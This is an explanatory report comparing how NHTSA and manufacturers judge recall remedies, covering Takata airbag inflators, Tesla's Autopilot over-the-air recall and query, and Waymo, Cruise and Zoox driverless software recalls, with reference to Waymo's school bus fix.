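The type of failure matters too. Salako and Muhammad show that failure records that don't distinguish between types can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. If one release made four mistakes around school buses, all unnecessary stops, and the next also made four, all illegal passes, a simple count would show no change.

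## Takata airbags: checking a recall that replaces a part

The school bus fix is hard to check partly because it is software and partly for reasons that apply to any recall. The Takata airbag recalls help separate these reasons because they replace a metal part, the inflator. They are the largest vehicle recalls in US history, covering about 67 million inflators in cars from 19 manufacturers.

### Why the inflators burst

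An airbag inflator is a small metal canister of propellant, which burns in a crash and fills the bag with gas. Takata used ammonium nitrate as the propellant. Years of humidity and large swings in temperature break it down, so that it burns too quickly. In extreme cases, the pressure bursts the canister and sends metal fragments into the car. NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States and lists at least 400 alleged injuries.

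In 2016, after confirming the cause, NHTSA expanded the recalls to all of Takata's front airbag inflators that used this propellant without a desiccant, or drying agent. The trade magazine ISHN reported that this would add an estimated 35 to 40 million inflators to the 28.8 million already under recall.

The danger depended on the type of inflator, its age and the local climate, and NHTSA could look up all three. NHTSA divided the country into three zones by heat and humidity and scheduled the oldest cars in the hottest places first. The first phase, in May 2016, covered cars from model year 2011 or earlier in Florida and Texas, but only those from 2004 or earlier in Minnesota.

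Most of the recalled inflators would have worked properly in a crash, just as Waymo's cars presumably handled most school buses correctly. But NHTSA didn't need to know exactly how often the inflators burst, because the ammonium nitrate can't degrade in a car once a dealer has removed it.

### Tracking the repairs

A dealer looks up the car by its vehicle identification number, replaces the inflator and records the repair. NHTSA gets its repair figures through the manufacturer, so they lag somewhat behind the repairs.

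Even a simple completion rate requires some judgment about which vehicles to count. Honda began writing to owners about one inflator recall, 20V026, in October 2020. According to NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 20V026* (2025), the recall covered 1,439,841 vehicles, and five years later Honda had repaired 76,141. It had removed another 477,339 from the count, presumably because they had been scrapped, stolen or exported, and could not reach the owners of 135,444. Honda had therefore repaired 5.3 percent of all the vehicles, or 7.9 percent excluding those it removed. Both rates are very low, and Honda repaired only 1,680 more vehicles in the last year the report covers.

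Since 2022, manufacturers have also been able to ask NHTSA to put owners who refuse the repair or never respond in separate categories. A dealer therefore may not have replaced every airbag that a manufacturer has "accounted for". Until February 2019, Ford combined temporary and final repairs in its figures, so it may have counted some cars twice.

A November 2015 consent order also required Takata to accept an independent monitor, John Buretta. Buretta (2020) reported in *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* that about 50 million of the 67 million inflators were repaired or otherwise accounted for. The completion rate was 79 percent in the ten groups of cars that NHTSA had prioritized, whereas recalls of older cars typically level off at about 60 percent.

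Once 60 percent of the cars had been repaired, the main difficulty was finding the owners of the rest. Registration records were wrong for about half of the remaining cars, and 20 to 30 percent of the ownership records for unrepaired older cars changed within a year. Manufacturers tried to trace owners through utility bills, license plate sightings and home visits. Some sent mystery shoppers to dealers to check how easily an owner could book a repair, but not how well technicians did the work. Nearly all of the monitor's program concerned the completion rate.

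Completion rates varied considerably between manufacturers. In March 2018, Honda had reached 70 percent and Toyota 61 percent (Claims Journal, 2018). By December 2020, thirteen manufacturers had reached at least 70 percent, seven of those had reached at least 80 percent, and one had passed 90 percent (NHTSA, *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls*, 2021).

The most recent national figure, from the vehicle history company CARFAX, is more than 4.8 million vehicles still waiting for the repair, down from 6 million two years earlier, according to Car Dealership Guy News. Consumer Reports dates the analysis to July 2026. Repairs explain only part of the drop, because some of the vehicles were scrapped. CARFAX notes that about 4.5 percent of vehicles are scrapped each year, which would account for roughly 530,000 of the 1.2 million. The rate is probably higher for these vehicles because they are old.

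The unrepaired cars are also becoming more dangerous, because the propellant keeps degrading. In February 2026, FCA, the maker of Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram, told the owners of about 225,000 unrepaired vehicles to stop driving them, according to CollisionWeek's *FCA Issues ‘Do Not Drive’ Warning for 225,000 Vehicles With Unrepaired Takata* (2026). By then, FCA had replaced more than 6.6 million inflators. On December 1, 2026, the trustee of a compensation fund for Takata's victims asked every state to require the repair before renewing a car's registration, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion*.

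### Testing inflators from old cars

Completion rates don't show whether the new inflators will last. Engineers can check by taking inflators out of cars that have been on the road for years, examining the propellant and firing some of the inflators in a laboratory. Firing an inflator destroys it, so the engineers must judge millions of parts from a sample. If they fired 3,000 inflators and none burst, they could use the rule of three to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, but only for inflators of the same type and age from a similar climate.

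The 2016 expansion left out Takata inflators that contain a drying agent, and Honda has run a monitoring program of this kind for them. Honda's *Takata Desiccated PSAN Inflator Monitoring Program Update* (2021) lists collecting and analyzing inflators from cars in use, as well as a field exposure test.

Long-term monitoring eventually led Honda and Toyota to announce a recall of about 1.6 million vehicles with such inflators on November 20, 2026, although none of the inflators had burst. Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026) reports that Honda had found possible degradation of the propellant in certain regions. NHTSA credited independent testing groups' analysis and computer models of degradation. Honda's part of the recall covers 810,592 vehicles in 14 states and territories, the same 14 that make up NHTSA's hottest and most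 humid zone.

This is a much better way to discover a defect than waiting for injuries. It was possible because propellant degrades well before an inflator bursts, and the degradation can be measured. The nearest equivalent for Waymo would be a rising rate of mistakes around school buses in simulation or in the cars' logs, but only Waymo can measure that.

### Replacements that had to be replaced

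Early in the recalls, there were not enough permanent replacements, so some manufacturers installed new copies of the same Takata part. NHTSA advised owners to accept them because a new inflator is less likely to burst than an old one, but the copies would also degrade. Honda later recalled 1.6 million vehicles that had received early Takata replacements, according to the Associated Press. The interim remedy worked as planned, but each of those cars needed a second visit to a dealer.

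In March 2019, Honda recalled about 1.1 million vehicles because another group of replacement inflators, installed by dealers on the driver's side, could also burst, CollisionWeek reported. These inflators, a type called PSDI-5D, did contain a drying agent. Consumer Recalls USA's *Driver Frontal Air Bag Inflator May Rupture* attributes the fault to a manufacturing error. Until this recall, all of those cars would have counted as successfully repaired.

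The 2026 recall may include some replacement inflators too. Toyota's list covers Corollas from 2003 to 2008, which were already on NHTSA's list for the earlier recalls, so dealers may have installed some of the inflators that Toyota now has to remove. The inflators could also be original parts from a different airbag in the same car.

A good replacement part can also be installed incorrectly. Ford found seven Ranger pickups with badly installed replacement inflators, and the technicians responsible told the company that they hadn't read the instructions, according to Consumer Reports. After an eighth case turned up in April 2023, Ford recalled 231,942 2004 to 2006 Rangers because the front passenger inflator might be installed incorrectly, the Associated Press reported. Ford presumably recalled so many trucks because the repair records didn't show which inflators had been installed correctly.

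Ford redesigned the installation kit so that the inflator fits only one way, which is a better safeguard than asking technicians to read the instructions more carefully, but it still had to get the trucks back. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* lists the new recall as 17.1 percent complete after eight quarters, or about 40,000 trucks. All of them had already been to a dealer or had a visit from a repair team for the first fix.

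### Comparing a new part with new software

| | Takata inflators | Waymo's school bus software |
|---|---|---|
| What is defective | A type of part, which age and climate make worse | The car's behavior in some encounters with school buses |
| Evidence that a car has the remedy | A dealer's record, or the part itself | The software version |
| How engineers test the remedy | They age inflators, inspect them and fire a sample | They replay drives, run simulations and watch the cars on the road |
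| How long the remedy stays in place | Usually until someone replaces the part | Until a later release changes the software |
| Who has the evidence | Dealers, 19 manufacturers, laboratories and NHTSA | Mainly Waymo |
| Time to reach every vehicle | Millions unrepaired after 12 years | 12 days |

The first row matters most because replacing a Takata inflator eliminates the danger of that inflator bursting, even if the new part has faults of its own. A software update can make Waymo cars' illegal passes of stopped school buses rarer but not impossible, so someone has to measure how much rarer they have become and decide whether that is enough.

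**Testing.** An inflator has a single function, and engineers know which conditions make it fail. They can therefore test the worst cases, such as the oldest inflators from the most humid states, and be fairly confident that the others are in better shape. Nobody has a comparable list of worst cases for a school bus encounter. The light, the road layout, the other traffic, the length of the stop and the answer from a remote worker in Michigan can all matter. A car that waits correctly behind a bus in heavy rain may still pass one on a clear morning, as happened on East Oltorf Street.

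An inflator only gets worse, and it does so slowly. If a sample is sound this year, similar inflators will probably be nearly as sound next year, and engineers can estimate when to test again. Software doesn't wear out, but a new release can bring back an old fault overnight (a regression). The Takata recalls had a similar problem when the PSDI-5D inflators corrected one fault but introduced another. But Honda could identify the cars that had received them, and the part did not change again the following month, as software can.

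**Access to evidence.** The Takata evidence was scattered and often poor. Dealers recorded the repairs, manufacturers added them up, and owners' addresses went out of date. But no single company controlled the evidence, so independent groups could test the same kinds of inflator, and a finding by one manufacturer was a warning to the others. Waymo's records are probably far more complete, but outsiders can check them only against school bus cameras and whatever NHTSA obtains. A consent order gave the Takata recalls an outside monitor, and NHTSA could seek one for a robotaxi company in the same way. That monitor would not have to trace owners, so it could spend that time checking whether the remedy works.

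### Where software is easier

Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days without sending any letters, while the manufacturers of cars with Takata inflators have spent years trying to find people who bought their cars used from owners who had since moved. Scale explains only a little of the difference. Honda's yearly gains on recall 20V026 were small because owners weren't bringing their cars in. Many of the later deaths would probably have been avoided if Takata's remedy had been a download to cars that one company owned.

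A failed remedy also matters less when it can be replaced quickly. When the PSDI-5D inflators turned out to be faulty, Honda had to ask the owners of 1.1 million cars to bring them back. Waymo can replace a bad update within days, or restore the previous version, if it notices the problem. Regulators therefore have good reason to tolerate some trial and error in software, but only if the company is looking closely for errors.

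Waymo also has no equivalent of the technicians who skipped the instructions. Engineers who test one copy of a release have, in effect, tested the code in every car, although the cars' sensors may differ slightly in condition. (The same uniformity means that a mistake reaches the whole fleet.)

Waymo's greatest advantage over the manufacturers in the Takata recall is that its cars keep records, so it can learn more about its fix in ten weeks than they could about their replacement inflators. An owner can't tell what condition an inflator is in until it fires, and most never fire. A Waymo car regularly meets stopped school buses and can log what it did each time. At an assumed 3,000 encounters a week, the fleet would have about 30,000 in ten school weeks. If cars still illegally passed 1 bus in 1,300 after the update, Waymo would expect about 23 violations in that time. Two or three would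 be strong evidence that the update had worked, while 20 would be a clear reason to try another fix.

If the software misses a school bus, the encounter may be missing from the logs' counts of both violations and total encounters. The Critic, Waymo's program for flagging bad driving, has the same weakness. Waymo could estimate how many encounters the software misses by comparing its logs with the footage from Austin's school buses.

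## Tesla Autopilot: a recall query about an over-the-air fix

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all of its cars on US roads, because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Like Waymo, Tesla sent the remedy over the air. Four months later, NHTSA opened a recall query, its check on an existing recall, because updated cars were still crashing in the same ways. Unlike Waymo's driverless cars, Autopilot needs a human driver to supervise it, so most of this remedy could work only by changing what drivers did.

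### The defect

Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must always watch the road and take over when necessary. Autosteer has warnings, checks and restrictions meant to keep the driver attentive, but Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) stated that these controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse."

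NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since August 2021, at first because of eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. By the end of August 2023 it had reviewed 956 crashes, according to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It excluded 489, for example because there was too little data or another driver was at fault. In the largest group of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. That group included 13 fatal crashes that killed 14 people.

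NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains how investigators judged whether drivers were paying attention. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where they could measure it, the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those 59 for ten or more. In a set of 135 incidents, 82 percent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. In one of the frontal crashes, in North Carolina in March 2023, a Model Y at highway speed hit and seriously injured a child getting off a school bus.

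These drivers had passed Tesla's checks for attentiveness, so NHTSA could treat the crashes as evidence of a defect and not just of bad driving.

Another group of crashes began when a driver nudged the wheel, which switched Autosteer off but left the cruise control on. The car kept its speed while nobody steered it. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes closely and found that 43 of the cars crashed within five seconds. Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves.

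### What the update changed

Tesla began sending the update on or shortly after December 12, 2023. It had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) matches to five problems:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't realize that Autosteer has switched off | An optional setting starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With it on, an accidental nudge of the wheel also switches off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
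| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension from Autopilot after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

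None of this makes the car better at detecting a stopped fire engine. A warning can prevent a crash only if it reaches the driver and the driver looks up with enough time to brake. Tesla's stated aim was to "further encourage" drivers to meet their responsibilities, a more modest goal than preventing misuse. The recall report includes no threshold for an acceptable level of misuse.

According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 89.7 percent of the cars had the remedy in the first report, for early 2024, and 98.8 percent had it by the end of 2025. The remaining 23,728 cars didn't have it because Tesla doesn't own them and can't install the software overnight as Waymo did. The figures count a car as remedied even if its owner never turned on the one-pull setting.

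### Crashes in updated cars

NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation on April 25, 2024 and opened the recall query, RQ24009, the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes behind the decision. In the letter it sent Tesla in May, the agency sorted them into the same three types as before:

| Type of crash | All crashes reviewed, 2018 to August 2023 | Of which August 2022 to August 2023 | Updated cars, to spring 2024 |
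|---|---|---|---|
| Car hit something in its path | 211 | 68 | 9 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 92 | 6 |
| Driver switched Autosteer off by accident | 111 | 56 | 5 |
| Total | 467 | 216 | 20 |

The 20 crashes included all three types, so the update had not eliminated any of them, but it may have made them less frequent. In the last year of the earlier review there were about 17 such crashes a month. In the four and a half months after the recall there were 20, or between four and five a month, an apparent fall of roughly three quarters.

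However, that comparison favors Tesla far too much. Cars received the update gradually, and the 20 crashes don't include those in cars still waiting for it. NHTSA called its count preliminary, and more reports could still arrive. In its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had found numerous reports of crashes that had happened "several months or more" earlier. Such late reporting makes the most recent months look safer than they were.

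Tesla also doesn't know about every crash. The automatic data it receives is largely limited to crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to police. A damaged antenna or a poor phone signal can stop even that data from reaching the company. The agency therefore considered the crash rate on Autopilot uncertain, and relied on the details of individual crashes instead of comparing rates.

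### NHTSA's own tests

NHTSA also tested updated cars at its Vehicle Research and Test Center. With the cabin camera covered, its engineers found no difference in when the old and new software began warning the driver.

This test is stronger evidence than the crash count because it checks directly whether the car warns the driver sooner, without estimates of how far people drove or how attentive they were. But it covered only the start of the warnings, and the update may have made a difference when the camera had a clear view. Testing without a clear camera view is still realistic, because a driver can cover the camera, and NHTSA's request that Tesla identify which cars have one suggests that some don't.

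The engineers also found that a driver could switch the one-pull setting on or off while driving. On cars that received the remedy as an update, the setting is off until the owner turns it on in a menu. This part of the remedy was meant for people who don't notice that Autosteer has stopped steering, and they may be the least likely to look for the setting.

Tesla had also changed the remedy after releasing it, altering the sensitivity of the attention checks that follow the start of Autopilot and how long the car makes them. NHTSA did not say whether the checks became stricter or looser. Either way, two cars that both counted as remedied could be monitoring their drivers differently.

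In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Koopman said Tesla had done as little as it thought NHTSA would let it get away with. The optional setting and the warning test support that view. But the suspensions were a substantial change, and nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA had the data to judge whether they worked.

### Updates outside the recall

Tesla had also released at least two related updates that it did not include in the recall. One was supposed to reduce crashes when a car skids on standing water, and the other high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. NHTSA had identified both conditions to Tesla before the recall, and wanted to know why Tesla had left the updates out.

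If an update corrects a safety defect, the law requires a recall, which includes letters to owners, a public report and quarterly figures. An ordinary update requires none of these. It also makes the recall remedy harder to evaluate. If fewer Teslas skidded off wet roads in 2024, evaluators could credit the recall remedy for an improvement caused by a separate update delivered at about the same time.

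Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, reported an earlier letter in which NHTSA asked whether the company would file a recall for another Autopilot update or give its legal reasons for declining. The site argued that Tesla had made that update proactively to improve safety and not in response to a defect. This argument has some merit, since a company that had to file a recall for every improvement might make fewer of them. But the legal duty to file depends on whether the car had a safety defect, whatever the company's intentions.

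An update released outside a recall can still work. In October 2023 Tesla began sending a software update to cars whose power steering could fail, but it filed no recall until February 2025. NHTSA closed that case in June 2026 because complaints had fallen markedly after the update, according to Jiemian News' *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026). A week later it closed an inquiry into Teslas that braked unexpectedly, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla had released an update for that problem in early 2022. Reports of the problem fell from 300 when the inquiry opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026).

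A decline this steep is decent evidence that the braking became rarer, though complaints can also drop because owners get used to a problem or tire of reporting it. Complaints can reveal such a change because drivers notice when a car brakes for no reason or the steering goes heavy, but hardly anyone complains that Autopilot warned them too seldom. Only 12 of the 467 crashes in the Autopilot investigation appear in NHTSA's count of owner complaints.

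NHTSA doesn't treat closing a case as proof that a fix worked. It closed an investigation of Tesla's Smart Summon, which moves a parked car with nobody at the wheel, after the company sent owners six updates. According to *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026), the agency said that closing the case "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist."

### What NHTSA asked Tesla for

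NHTSA's letter of May 6, 2024 contains 17 requests, and the most valuable is for mileage. The agency asked for the miles driven with and without Autopilot, by month from January 2021 until the recall and by week after it. For the weeks after the recall, Tesla had to separate the Autopilot miles driven in cars with the remedy from those driven in cars without it.

This allows a comparison of crashes per Autopilot mile before and after the update. It also allows a comparison between updated cars and cars still waiting for the update in the same week, when both groups faced the same weather and the same delays in crash reporting. About 209,000 cars were still waiting as of the first quarterly report, enough for a useful comparison group. The groups may differ slightly, since owners who install updates promptly may also be more careful drivers.

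In its December 2025 letter to Waymo, NHTSA asked for a single total of encounters per car, which is less suited to this purpose. But the agency wrote the letter a week before Waymo filed its recall, and may have asked for better figures since.

For each crash, Tesla had to give the software version, whether the car had the remedy, and the time between the last warning and the impact. The timing helps separate crashes where the monitoring failed to warn the driver from those where it gave a warning well in advance but the driver didn't respond. NHTSA also asked for weekly counts of warnings, but those are harder to interpret because a rise could come from stricter checks or from less attentive drivers.

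For each of the five changes, NHTSA asked how Tesla had tested it on people and whether Tesla had predicted what percentage of crashes it would prevent. A prediction made before the release would give the agency something to compare the results with. For updates outside the recall, NHTSA asked for both the expected and the actual reduction in crashes.

### Tesla's position and the state of the query

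Tesla never accepted NHTSA's reasoning, and wrote in its recall report that it was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". NHTSA still described its own findings as in line with Tesla's conclusion. Tesla has also said repeatedly that Autopilot doesn't make a car self-driving and is meant for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel (Insurance Journal, 2024). That is true of the design, but it doesn't answer NHTSA's objection that Autopilot made it too easy to stop paying attention.

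Tesla's answers to the letter are not public. Tesla sent the first batch on July 1, 2024 and asked NHTSA to keep all of it confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). Seven answers were still outstanding in August, including those on all five changes and on the updates outside the recall. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) extended the deadline to August 28 so that Tesla could use a new upload system.

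That memo seems to be the last public sign of activity. As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years after the query opened, NHTSA does not appear to have closed it or published any findings, and Tesla does not appear to have made a further recall as a result. The lack of findings could mean that the remedy worked, that it didn't, or that the data are inconclusive.

Crashes have continued. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described three in which Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly on. NHTSA excluded Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, from the recall query, and redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn about such crashes. It is also impossible to tell from three fatal crashes whether the remedy reduced the risk without knowing how many miles were driven.

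### What carries over to a driverless fleet

NHTSA could test Tesla's remedy because anyone can buy a Tesla, cover the camera and time the warnings. A similar test of a Waymo robotaxi would need the company's cooperation or an order from the agency, because the cars aren't for sale. NHTSA would also learn less from it. A few drives are enough to check a warning that should start at the same point every time, but a car that passes 1 school bus in 1,300 would probably get through a week of tests without passing any.

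The questions about human attention mostly don't apply to a car with no driver, but they do apply to remote assistance. The worker in Michigan who wrongly cleared a Waymo to pass a school bus in January 2026 was also supervising an automated system through a screen. NHTSA could ask Waymo whether it had tested that screen on people and how often they answered wrongly, much as it asked Tesla about its alerts.

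Tesla's owners decide when to install an update and which settings to use, and their cars differ. In a separate investigation of how Tesla's software detects poor visibility, NHTSA (2026) planned to examine which cars had received an improved version and which were compatible with it. Waymo can put the same release and settings on every car of a given type, and nobody can switch the fix off from the driver's seat. If its cars keep passing school buses after an update, the cause can't be owners who didn't install it or who changed a setting.

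Because of that control, Waymo lacks the comparison group that Tesla got by accident. Once the whole fleet has a release, engineers can compare its performance only with that of an earlier period, when the traffic, the routes and the number of people watching may have been different. Waymo could update half its cars and wait a few weeks before updating the rest, but it could hardly justify leaving a known fault in cars that drive near children. If it kept the cars without the update away from school buses, it would have no school bus encounters from them to compare.

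## Waymo's gate collisions and Cruise: what NHTSA accepted as proof

NHTSA has closed several investigations of driverless cars after the companies recalled their software. Those fleets had no comparison group either, so the agency had to judge the updates in other ways. It explained its decisions to close the investigations only briefly, but the companies' recall reports show some of what it knew at the time.

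### Collisions with gates and chains

On May 13, 2024, NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24016 into Waymo's fifth-generation ADS, the same generation that later passed school buses. NHTSA had reports of 22 incidents, including 17 crashes, from a fleet it estimated at 444 cars. Some cars had hit gates, chains or parked vehicles. Others had entered construction zones or driven in lanes for oncoming traffic. NHTSA wrote in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) that several cars had hit "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid."

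Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. NHTSA had cited seven, and Waymo told the agency about the other nine. None caused an injury.

Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank. It wrote only that the collisions resulted from how the software detected the object or how it responded to the detection. In the first case, a car might fail to detect a thin chain across a driveway. In the second, it might detect a gate but drive into it anyway. Waymo did not say how many of the 16 collisions had each cause, or what the new software did differently. It reported that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but gave no figure.

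Waymo was already working on the problem when the investigation began. It installed the final version between November 7 and December 26, 2024, taking seven weeks, compared with 12 days for the school bus fix. The last of the 16 collisions happened on December 11, during the rollout. It is not public whether that car already had the update, as is also the case for the five Austin violations of November 2025.

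When Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on May 1, 2025, all 1,212 recalled cars had already been running the new software for four months.

### Seven months with the new software

NHTSA closed the investigation on July 25, 2025. It cited its analysis of the available data and two recalls (Shepardson, 2025, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*). One was the gate recall, and the other covered 672 vehicles and followed a collision with a utility pole (NHTSA, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash*).

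The fully updated fleet had been driving for seven months when NHTSA closed the case. In the nine and a half months up to December 11, 2024, Waymo's cars had hit at least nine gates or similar barriers. That rate implies about seven more collisions by late July, and more given that the fleet was growing. Seven months without any would therefore be strong evidence that the update had worked, though the same period would prove little about a fix for a much rarer fault.

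It's unclear whether there were any collisions after December 11. Waymo's recall report lists none but doesn't rule them out, and Shepardson gives no count for the updated cars.

Waymo has reported at least one similar collision since the update. In Los Angeles in July 2025, a car stopped for a closed barrier arm at a parking lot entrance, then moved forward and hit it at 2 mph, according to Waymo's account, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The car had evidently detected the arm, so the problem was its response, one of the two faults in the recall. The exact date is redacted, so the collision may have happened before or after NHTSA closed the case. In August, a Waymo car in Phoenix was going 29 mph when it hit a fallen utility line hanging in its lane, according to another report on Platform Aeronaut. Utility lines are probably difficult to detect for much the same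 reasons as chains.

These two incidents don't show that the update failed, since Waymo had claimed only to have made such collisions less likely. Simply counting later crash reports wouldn't establish whether it worked either, because NHTSA changed its reporting rules in 2025. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded research group IIHS, says companies previously had to report even very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside entering a parking lot. Some minor gate collisions may now go unreported, so the number of reports could fall even if the cars drive no better. But IIHS notes that driverless cars carry expensive sensors, so even a light impact can cause enough damage to be reportable.

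### What the gate recall did not cover

The investigation covered much more than gate collisions. By the end, NHTSA had 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The gate recall accounts for only 16 collisions. Neither of the two recalls NHTSA cited dealt with cars entering construction zones or driving in the wrong lane. The agency may have concluded from Waymo's data that those problems were too rare or too minor to require a recall. Waymo did recall its cars over construction zones in June 2026, but that recall concerned closed freeways, and the fault may have been new.

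NHTSA's June 2024 letter asked Waymo for the miles driven and the number of incidents for each month and area, separating cars with a human supervisor from those without. With these figures, the agency could calculate a monthly incident rate and check whether it fell after a particular update. But the request covered only the period up to June 30, 2024, four months before Waymo released the final update, so NHTSA would have needed later figures to judge the remedy. Waymo did supply some later information, including details of the December collision.

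The data could also cover only software that already existed. The Waymo software release with the school bus fault is dated August 20, 2025, less than four weeks after NHTSA closed the case. By October 17, NHTSA had opened a new investigation of the same driving system.

### Hard braking at Cruise and Zoox

NHTSA relied more openly on a company's own figures in a case involving Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM). In December 2022 the agency began investigating reports that Cruise's cars braked too hard, risking rear-end collisions, or stopped and blocked the road.

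NHTSA analyzed 7,632 hard-braking events and determined that Cruise's cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist. It also collected information from five other operators of driverless cars. It found that no incident in which a car became stuck had led to a crash or injury.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) says that in February 2024 the company showed NHTSA data indicating that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, and that software updates had made this rarer still. On July 17, NHTSA asked Cruise to file a recall for the updates it had already made so that the agency could close the case. Cruise disagreed that a recall was necessary but filed one on August 9. NHTSA closed the investigation 11 days later, citing the recall and its own analysis, which included Cruise's data showing less hard braking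 after the updates.

NHTSA gave nearly the same reasons for closing a case against Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in March 2025. Zoox's cars had contributed to four collisions by braking suddenly, three of which caused injuries. All the affected cars had new software by November 7, 2024, and Zoox filed a recall the following March. NHTSA closed the case 18 days later, citing company data "demonstrating a resolution of these hard braking incidents".

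Hard braking suits this kind of evidence because cars record it automatically and it happens often. With thousands of events to compare, even a modest improvement should show up quickly. But NHTSA's count for Cruise included every event above certain thresholds, whether or not the car had a good reason to brake. A lower count could partly reflect easier traffic, or cars that now sometimes failed to brake hard when they should.

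Another weakness is that the road data Cruise presented in February 2024 must have come almost entirely from earlier software, because the company had stopped its driverless cars in October 2023. Cruise kept updating the software until May 2024. When NHTSA closed the case in August, those later updates had been on the road for about three months, in cars with human safety drivers.

### The San Francisco crash and Cruise's recall

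Cruise had stopped its driverless service because of a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard and steered right but still hit the pedestrian, who ended up underneath it. The car stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

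Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes the second part of the crash to a software error. After a collision, the software could either pull the car over out of traffic or keep it where it was. It wrongly classified this impact as a side collision and selected pulling over. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to review the crash, reached much the same conclusion in a report released in January 2024. Exponent's finding makes Cruise's explanation more credible but doesn't show how the updated software would behave after other collisions.

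On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a human driver, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere. Because California issues permits, it could keep Cruise's driverless cars off its roads until the company satisfied the state that they were safe. NHTSA doesn't issue permits for driverless taxis, so it usually has to gather evidence of a defect while the cars keep driving.

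In early November, Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars to update the part that detects collisions and chooses how to respond. It reported that a car with the new version "would have remained stationary" on October 2. This test is useful but easy to pass, because software that always stayed put after a collision would pass it too. Such software would leave cars blocking traffic after every minor bump, and NHTSA was already investigating Cruise's cars for getting stuck. To show that the update worked properly, Cruise would have needed to test it on many different collisions, including some where the car ought to pull over. Cruise had run extensive simulations to estimate how often the fault could recur, but its report doesn't include results from running the new software in those simulations.

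Cruise estimated from those simulations and its past driving data that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. No fleet could quickly confirm on the road that it had fixed a fault this rare. By the rule of three, Cruise would have needed to drive 30 million miles without a recurrence to be 95 percent confident that the new rate was below one in 10 million miles, and 300 million miles for one in 100 million. For comparison, Waymo's software had driven about 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA.

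### How far Cruise had resumed driving

Cruise installed the update on its supervised test cars first and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before that fleet returned to service. It later stopped the supervised cars as well, and restarted them on May 14, 2024. According to Insurance Journal, Cruise was still working in August toward operating without safety drivers and taking paying passengers. GM announced in December 2024 that it would end the robotaxi business.

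So the remedy ran in supervised driving for about seven months after the restart, and apparently never in a public driverless service. The supervised miles were a poor test for this fault because it appeared only after a collision, when a safety driver would normally take control before the software could pull over.

NHTSA closed its Cruise investigation on January 14, 2025, citing two reasons. The recall was intended to address the defect, and Cruise had ceased operations, so none of its software was still in use on public roads. Neither reason is evidence that the update worked. Closing the case was still reasonable, because the software no longer posed a risk on public roads and the agency reserved the right to act if circumstances changed.

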